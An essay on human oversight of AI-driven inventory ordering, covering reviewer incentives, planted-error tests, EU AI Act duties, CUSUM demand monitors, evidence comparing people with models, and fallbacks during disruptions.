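R must be at least 20 when one order in ten is wrong, and at least 200 when one in 100 is wrong. The firm pays R for each correct order, so it pays R on every order if the planner checks them all. If one order in 100 is wrong and an error costs the firm 500, a check saves the firm 5 on average and costs the planner only 2. Both could therefore gain from checking, but the firm would not pay 200 per order to save 5.

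*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect month, may slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer. Checking only a random sample of orders doesn't solve the problem either, because a careless planner's sample will also be nearly perfect.

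The proof assumes that people care only about pay and effort, and that pay cannot be negative. But many planners check orders because they take pride in the work or would hate to cause a shortage. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. This is plausible, but the model cannot prove it because it is one of the model's assumptions.

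Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant wrong recommendations in a small share of cases, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay the planner a bonus for each one corrected. If 2 per cent of orders are sentinel tasks, a bonus of 100 for each gives the planner an expected 2 for checking an order, enough to compensate for the effort. The firm also pays only about 2 per order, however rarely the system makes a mistake of its own. This works only if planners can't tell sentinel tasks from ordinary orders. To create them, Yin and colleagues suggest either altering correct outputs or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes look more natural, but a firm with an accurate system will have few of them.

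Firms can also reduce the number of checks. According to Knowledge at Wharton, organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with one that is uniformly reliable. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 orders and each check costs 2. If the errors could be anywhere, checking every order costs 2,000, or 200 per error. If all 10 are among 50 orders from new suppliers, checking only those costs 100, or 10 per error. The planner also has good reason to stay alert, because one in five of the checked orders contains a mistake.

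Software can also do the first check. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes "AI judges", models that score or veto other agents' proposals and can do so far more often than human reviewers. Boredom and concern about bonuses don't affect their reviews. However, a judge built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and it would lack the information that employees pick up in informal conversation.

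### What European law requires

Some firms are legally required to provide human oversight, even if it isn't profitable. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

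Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

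Most of the decisions that planners handle, such as ordering pasta or planning an ordinary delivery route, are not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The list does include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, for example a system that monitors water pressure. It also includes systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits.

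The last item makes staff scheduling a borderline case. It probably doesn't cover a program that fills Saturday's shifts based on forecast demand and staff availability, but probably does cover one that gives the best shifts to the fastest sellers. A dispatch system could also become covered, even if its purpose stays the same, if someone adds drivers' ratings to the rule that assigns jobs. Article 6 exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people.

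These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. A firm choosing a scheduling system now will probably still be using it in December 2027.

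### Does requiring oversight add control?

The best argument for a legal duty is that firms leave other people's losses out of their calculations. When the shop decides whether a review is worth 2, it counts only its own shortages and leftovers. If a scheduling system wrongly marks a worker as unreliable and gives her fewer hours, she bears most of the loss. A review that costs the firm 2 and saves her 50 is worth having, but the firm has little reason to pay for it. Even if the system is accurate on average, she also needs somebody who can look at her case and change the decision.

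In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green disputed that such rules work. As Wilson and colleagues recount, he argued that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, requiring oversight can make matters worse by letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. For example, an agency can blame the caseworker who signed a decision, even if the caseworker had only two minutes to review it and no way to see the error.

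Adding a person to an automated decision can reduce legal protection. The EU's data protection law gives people particular rights over decisions based "solely on automated processing". Wilson and colleagues point out that most systems involve a person, so they are likely to fall outside those rules, and the people affected may learn very little about what that person does. The UK's data protection regulator says that human input has to be "meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues find that suppliers and users rarely make clear how they will achieve this.

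Responsibility can also become hard to assign. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank where an AI model and a loan officer, working as a team, have been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The officer says she followed the workflow, the vendor says the model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't find a single action that caused the harm.

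Articles 14 and 26 answer part of this criticism. They require competence, authority and support, which a nominal reviewer lacks, and they put duties on the provider and the deployer as well as the reviewer. But telling people about automation bias may do little to reduce it, and a firm can hold training certificates for a reviewer who has only 18 seconds per case. Green's criticism seems right about any rule that a firm can satisfy just by appointing someone. It is much weaker where the firm must show that the reviewer finds errors and can correct them, which it can measure.

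### Testing whether it works

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* recommends periodically giving reviewers outputs known to be wrong and recording whether they notice. The software should keep the correct order and restore it before anything goes to the supplier. Reviewers behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a firm can tell them that tests happen without saying when.

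Small tests give imprecise estimates of how many errors a planner catches. If a planner catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. If the planner catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. The firm should also count how many correct orders the planner rejects, since a planner who rejects every order will catch every error.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. A planner may reliably notice an order of 1,170 that should be 117 and still approve an order of 117 when mean demand has risen to 130. To test for the second kind of error, the firm can use an old case in which the evidence was available at the time, for example in a supplier's email, and see whether the planner looks for it.

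Override rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. Suppose planners used to change 3 per cent of routine orders and have now accepted 500 in a row. At the old rate they would have changed about 15, so chance does not explain the difference. Either the system has improved or the planners have stopped checking, and planting a few errors can help to show which. A high override rate does not prove that oversight is working either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.

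Review times can show that planners had too little time to check orders. If opening the supplier's record takes ten seconds and the median review takes four, most orders went through without anyone looking at the record. A planner who is reading the orders should take longer over strange ones, so spending six seconds on both an order for 117 and an order for 1,170 is a bad sign. A long review time is weaker evidence that the planner checked the order, because the window may have been open during lunch. Once planners know that the firm watches these times, they will learn to wait before clicking.

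The last test is to have planners work without the system, as the Polish doctors did. If planners already write down their own estimates before seeing the system's, the firm can track the accuracy of their estimates over the years. It should start tracking before it automates the orders, or it will have nothing to compare later estimates with.

A firm that relies on real orders will be slow to detect a planner's loss of skill. Suppose a planner's typical error in judging mean demand grows from 10 to 15 units. Weekly demand varies by 20 units whatever the planner does, so the typical gap between forecast and sales grows only from about 22 to 25. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change, the firm would need about 630 unaided forecasts from before it and 630 from after. In an exercise with invented products, the firm knows the true mean and can measure the planner's error directly,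 so about 50 forecasts before and 50 after would be enough. The exercise can also include a late supplier or a factory closure, so that planners practise cases they will one day have to handle themselves.

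## Acting when conditions have changed

Planners who practise on invented factory closures will eventually face a real one. The firm should decide in advance how it will detect a change, judge whether it is real, limit what the system may do alone, switch to a fallback, and restore automation. These choices are much harder to make well during a shortage.

### A monitor for forecast errors

The simplest alarm goes off after one large error, such as three standard deviations, which is 60 units for the shop. If mean demand rises from 100 to 130, weekly demand exceeds 160 only about 7 per cent of the time, so this alarm takes 15 weeks on average to go off. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor is quicker because it adds up smaller errors in the same direction.

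Let z be the week's error in standard deviations, (demand − forecast)/20. The monitor keeps two totals, both starting at zero:

H = max(0, last week's H + z − 0.5)

L = max(0, last week's L − z − 0.5)

The total H grows when demand keeps exceeding the forecast, and the total L grows when demand keeps falling short of it. The 0.5 is an allowance that reduces both totals in ordinary weeks. The alarm sounds when either total passes 5.

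Suppose mean demand jumps to 140, and demand over the next four weeks is 136, 150, 128 and 146. The errors are 1.8, 2.5, 1.4 and 2.3 standard deviations, so H rises to 1.3, 3.3, 4.2 and 6.0. The alarm sounds in the fourth week, although no single error reached three standard deviations.

*XCHART Statement*, a 1999 manual page for the statistics package SAS, tabulates the average time to an alarm. Applied to the shop, its figures are:

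| Change in mean demand | Weeks to an alarm, threshold 5 | Weeks to an alarm, threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 465 | 1,277 |
| 10 units | 38 | 51 |
| 20 units | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| 30 units | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 40 units | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The monitor is slow to detect a change of 10 units, but such a change raises the shop's expected weekly cost only from 28 to about 32.

For one product, a false alarm every 465 weeks is about one every nine years. A firm that checks 10,000 products every week gets about 21 false alarms a week. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, that is three and a half hours of work a week. A threshold of 6 would reduce the false alarms to about 8 a week and delay the detection of a 40-unit jump by less than a week.

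The real number of false alarms will probably be higher. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a help page for another statistics package, warns that such figures assume a known mean and standard deviation, which users are unlikely to have. A standard deviation estimated from one year of weekly data is typically off by about 10 per cent. If the firm's estimated standard deviations are 18 when the true values are 20, it will get about 50 false alarms a week.

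Stockouts can also hide a change in demand. If the shop stocks 117 units and records only sales, the largest error it can record is 0.85 standard deviations, so H can rise by at most 0.35 a week. Even if demand had tripled, the alarm would take 15 weeks to sound. A firm should therefore treat repeated stockouts as a separate warning.

Checking more often speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. If the shop checks daily and its daily sales are independent, a rise of 40 units a week is about 0.75 standard deviations of daily sales. The monitor detects the rise after about 17 days instead of 28, but 10,000 items now produce 21 false alarms a day. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) proposes real-time monitoring of this general kind, using data from inside and outside the firm, to detect panic buying before it reaches its full extent.

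### Checking the alarm and using outside news

Most alarms in a quiet period are false. If demand really changes for 5 of the 10,000 items each week, only about one alarm in five is real. The planner should first rule out a fault in the data, such as a supplier that has switched from single units to cases, and then check which other items have raised alarms. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 35 alarms in a week, and they would be scattered across the range. If 60 items raise an alarm and 45 of them are pasta, rice and tinned food, something has affected those products as a group.

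The planner then needs to find the cause of the change, because the cause suggests how long it will last. A rival's closure and a week-long festival can produce the same forecast errors at first. Ordering for a mean of 130 is right if the rival has closed, but wasteful once the festival ends.

News from outside the data can make the monitor unnecessary. A planner who walks past the closed competitor on Saturday can change that week's order, while the monitor needs nearly six weeks to detect the change. Each week of delay costs the shop about 40, so acting at once saves about 230. Some changes, such as a strike or a new customs duty, have a known start date, so the planner can prepare before any sale is lost.

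If a rumour is too weak to justify changing an order, the planner can still use it by setting H to 2.5, halfway to the threshold, for the products concerned. If the rumour is true and demand rises by 30 units, the average delay falls from nearly six weeks to between three and four. If it is false, H will usually fall back to zero, and the firm will have lost very little.

### Do people do better in new conditions?

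Many writers assume that people are at their best when conditions change. In *Beyond human-in-the-loop*, a 2025 study based on 28 interviews at nine firms, Hao, Demir and Eyers say that intuition and experience can work better than pure analysis in a disruption. Interviews can show how people work with a system, but not whether their orders were better than the system's.

In 2020, Blue Yonder's *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19* reported that retailers needed human intervention during the pandemic because their existing processes couldn't keep up. Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software, carried out the study with the University of Warwick. The study is evidence that people had to intervene, but we can't judge from it whether they did so well.

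Research on financial analysts provides better evidence for human judgement. In *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, a preliminary draft, Ye (2025) compared analysts' earnings forecasts with those of machine learning during more than 200 economic shocks across 47 countries. Ye divided the gap between the two into soft information (context and non-public insight), bias and noise. Soft information significantly improved the analysts' forecasts, but an analyst who has it can still forecast worse than the model because of bias and noise.

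In a later paper covering 1985 to 2024, Ye (2025) found that analysts did relatively better where data were richer and companies more transparent. This is some evidence against the idea that people are most useful where data are lacking. It suggests that they need some information to interpret, such as what a supplier tells them over the phone.

When Chinese cities locked down, buyers at the online retailer Alibaba did worse than an algorithm. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes the 2023 study, by Liu, Lin and Zhang of Alibaba and Xin of Chicago Booth. The buyers placed panic orders, which passed exaggerated swings in demand on to suppliers. The algorithm had learned from past deliveries how long suppliers took and how much of each order they sent, so it could respond when these changed. Three of the four researchers work for Alibaba, whose algorithm they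 tested. It also matters that this disruption, unlike a shop closing across the road, showed up in data the algorithm received.

*Algorithm Aversion During Disruptions* (2024) found a similar result for safety stock, the extra stock that firms hold against surprises. It used one retail company's data from before and after a disruption. In a simulation, the algorithm's decisions significantly outperformed those of the staff, who had moved away from it during the disruption. A simulation relies on assumptions about how the rest of the supply chain would have responded, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

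Even experts' early forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic were poor. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to predict four figures for the end of that year, such as the number of deaths. Their 2021 paper, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, reports that the experts were more accurate than the laypeople but still substantially underestimated the pandemic. Participants also gave ranges that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average, but the experts' contained 1.8. The study did not include a model, but the experts' confidence was too high after conditions changed, as a model's often is.

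No published study seems to compare planners' orders with a model's during the trade disruptions of 2025 and 2026. Stories of buyers who rushed goods in ahead of a tariff are easy to find, but they rarely include buyers who did the same and were left with excess stock.

### Hurricane forecasters and AI models

Hurricane forecasting has the best records of how people and models perform on the same unfamiliar events. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm and checks every forecast for accuracy after the season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2025, the first season in which the center's forecasters used AI models in their daily work. The table gives average errors, first for the official forecast and then for the average of Google DeepMind's AI forecasts.

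| | One day ahead | Three days ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, position (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic, wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

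The AI model was clearly better at predicting position three days ahead, with errors 18 per cent smaller in the Atlantic. The forecasters were better at predicting wind speed in the eastern Pacific and close to the model in the Atlantic. The Atlantic figures for five days ahead come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms, so the small differences in those figures are weak evidence of which was better.

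Forecasters look at the models before they decide, so the official forecast combines the work of people and models. It often predicted position less accurately than the best model alone, but nobody knew before the season which of a dozen models would turn out best. That defence is weaker in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in preliminary figures to 6 September, DeepMind's model again beat the official forecasts of position, this time across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific.

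Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, is the nearest equivalent to a sudden shift in demand. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the forecasters detected more of these cases than the models available at the time did, and scored higher on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. This is the strongest evidence here for human judgement in unusual conditions, but the Center only began using AI models in June 2025, so most of the comparison is with older models.

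The forecasters' predictions also changed less from one forecast to the next than those of several of the older models, which helps anyone deciding whether to move lorries. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's head of operations, says individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. Specialists then judge which models suit the storm and blend their forecasts.

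A hurricane specialist makes hundreds of forecasts and soon learns how each turned out. Few planners have comparable experience, and a buyer may see only one pandemic in a career. It seems unsafe to assume that people will do better than a model just because conditions are new. They have a better chance when they have information the model lacks or have often practised on similar events.

### Noticing a problem and knowing the remedy

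A person can be right that the model is wrong and still make the order worse. The supermarket managers in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* noticed that they had run out of stock, and then ordered less than the system proposed. In the classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, participants often departed furthest from the agent's order just after a spike in demand, although they couldn't know from the spike alone whether demand would stay high.

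The beer game, which John Sterman analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), is the best-known demonstration of people responding badly to a change in conditions. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders from the next, and deliveries take several weeks. Customer demand changes only once, rising from 4 cases a week to 8 in the fifth week, yet orders swung wildly and players' costs averaged about ten times what a good ordering rule would have achieved. Players ordered more when stock ran low but gave too little weight to beer already on its way. Afterwards, many blamed fluctuating customer demand.

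The shop's planner could make the same mistake. Suppose a product's orders take three weeks to arrive, unsold stock can be sold later, and demand rises from 100 to 130 a week. Each weekly delivery already on the way is for 100, so stock falls another 30 below target in each of the first three weeks. The planner should order 220 at the end of the first week, to cover the new weekly demand of 130 and the full shortfall of 90, and then order 130 a week.

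A planner who forgets about units already on their way orders 130 plus that week's gap every time. The first four orders are 160, 190, 220 and 190, which include 240 extra units when only 90 were needed. By the seventh week, the shop has 150 units too many. The planner then cuts orders sharply, even to zero, and by the tenth week stock is below target again. If other shops do the same, their supplier's orders surge and then collapse.

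An inventory formula automatically subtracts the goods already on order. So once the planner has noticed the change, it is often best to enter the new mean of 130 and let the formula calculate the orders, unless deliveries have gone missing.

The right response to a change can be unclear even when everyone has the same news. On 2 April 2025, the US government announced high tariffs on imports from many countries. A week later, it suspended most of the country-specific rates for 90 days. An importer who noticed the change at once and paid for air freight to beat the deadline may well have regretted that decision.

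### Limiting what the system may do

After a serious alarm, the firm can restrict the system's decisions before anyone knows the cause. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses a guardrail in which a person sets upper and lower bounds, and any system decision outside them is moved to the nearest bound. With a sound model and plenty of data, the guardrail usually adds nothing. It can help when the model leaves out important knowledge, has the wrong form, or learns from contaminated data, all of which are more likely after conditions change. So it makes sense to tighten the bounds after an alarm and loosen them later.

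In the pasta example, a model that adapts very quickly to the first week's 300 customers might order 317 packets just as demand falls to 60, leaving 257 unsold. An upper bound of 200 on the order would reduce the unsold packets to 140. A model that treats the second week's recorded sales of zero as zero demand might order nothing, and a lower bound of 80 would prevent this.

The firm can restrict the system's ordering only for the affected products and let it keep ordering the others, such as socks. It can also require a person to approve orders that it can't cancel, and stop the model from retraining on data from the unusual weeks until someone has marked them as unusual.

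### Choosing a fallback

A fallback replaces the system's usual ordering method until the firm trusts that method again. The table shows the shop's expected weekly cost when the shop suspects, but isn't sure, that demand has risen to 130. Under the simple rule, the shop orders last week's demand plus a margin of 24 units. The figures for this rule apply once a full week has passed since the change in demand.

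| Response | Mean still 100 | Mean has risen to 130 | Mean has fallen to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on and order 117 | 28 | 68 | 57 |
| Widen the safety margin and order 125 | 30 | 48 | 65 |
| Follow the simple rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Planner enters a mean of 130, so the formula orders 147 | 47 | 28 | 87 |

A wider safety margin is an inexpensive way to protect against a rise in demand. If the only alternative is to carry on as before, widening the margin is worthwhile once the chance of demand rising to 130 exceeds about 9 per cent. A firm can do this for thousands of items in minutes, so it suits the first hours after an alarm. It is a poor choice for fresh food, and it makes things worse if demand has fallen. *Forecasting* noted in 2020 that firms were building spare capacity, stock and redundancy into their operations. But if all of a supplier's customers widen their margins in the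 same week, they may cause the shortage they are trying to avoid.

The simple rule is never the cheapest choice if the mean can only be 100 or 130, but it works without anyone knowing the new level of demand, or even whether demand rose or fell. It can also be applied instantly and to every item. However, it needs data on actual demand rather than sales, because a week of empty shelves would otherwise lead to an order of 24.

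Entering a new mean and letting the formula calculate the orders works best once someone understands the change. Kesavan and colleagues studied merchants who raised profit by changing forecasts in this way, although not in a crisis. A planner who decides that demand for tinned food has risen by 60 per cent can change 500 orders with one entry. If the estimate is wrong, all 500 orders will be wrong, so a second person should check it.

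Scenario plans take weeks to write but can be used in minutes. They suit decisions with long delays, such as booking ships or qualifying a second supplier. A plan can help even if it doesn't identify the right cause. Hardly any retailer had a plan for a lockdown in 2020, but a plan for demand doubling and deliveries halving would have covered much of what happened with pasta.

Direct human control is the slowest fallback and should cover only a few critical items, such as infant formula or a part that a factory can't run without. It is most useful when the planner can get new information or negotiate, for example by asking the supplier for priority.

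### When there are too few people

Switching to manual is often not feasible, even though it can sound like the safest plan. Suppose five planners manage the 10,000 items and each works 40 hours a week. Together they have 200 hours, or 72 seconds per item. If each order takes three minutes, they can order 4,000 items, and the other 6,000 go without an order. If two of the planners are ill, as could easily happen in a pandemic, the remaining three can order only 2,400.

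Three minutes per item is optimistic in a crisis, when the planner may need to call a supplier and wait for an answer. At 15 minutes per item, five planners can handle 800 items a week, or 8 per cent of the range. They may also be out of practice at ordering without AI support, and frightened planners tend to order too much.

The firm therefore has to decide in advance what happens to the other 9,200 items. Those items could follow the simple rule or stay on the usual system within tighter bounds, but a default of ordering nothing unless a planner enters an order would empty the shelves. The firm also needs a ranked list of the critical 800, because without one planners will probably start with whichever supplier or store manager complains the most.

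### Restoring automation

Fallbacks and overrides tend to stay in place after the conditions that justified them have changed. A planner who sets the pasta order to 300 in the first week of a panic and forgets about it will have 240 packets too many in the third week. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) points out that overrides stay fixed while the system's forecast keeps changing. It sets out rules, applied every week, for removing overrides, such as returning to the system's forecast once it has caught up with the override. It also compares the weighted errors of the overrides with those of the system, so that planners can see where their changes still help.

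To make such a comparison, the firm has to keep the system producing forecasts without acting on them. Suppose the firm will restore automatic ordering if the average error over four weeks is within 15 units of zero. A model whose forecasts are right on average again passes this test about 87 per cent of the time, while one whose forecasts are still 30 units too low on average passes only about 7 per cent of the time. The system's errors should also be smaller than those of the fallback over the same weeks.

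Once a panic has ended, the firm's old model may be adequate. But if a competitor has closed permanently, the old conditions won't return, and the firm needs a model fitted to the new ones. Fitting one can take a while because only data from the weeks since the closure are fully relevant. *Forecasting* warned in 2020 that restarted demand would leave shorter histories and make traditional models less viable.

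Restoring automation in stages is safer. The firm might start with cheap items whose orders it can cancel, leave the critical items until last, and keep the tighter bounds for another month. It should reset the monitor's totals to zero and re-estimate the standard deviation, or the old errors may set off a new alarm immediately. The standard for restoring automation should also be stricter than the standard for keeping it, so that products don't switch back and forth every few weeks.

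The firm should name in advance the person who can restore automation and set a date by which they must decide. Otherwise the shop could easily keep using the simple rule for years, at 40 a week instead of 28.
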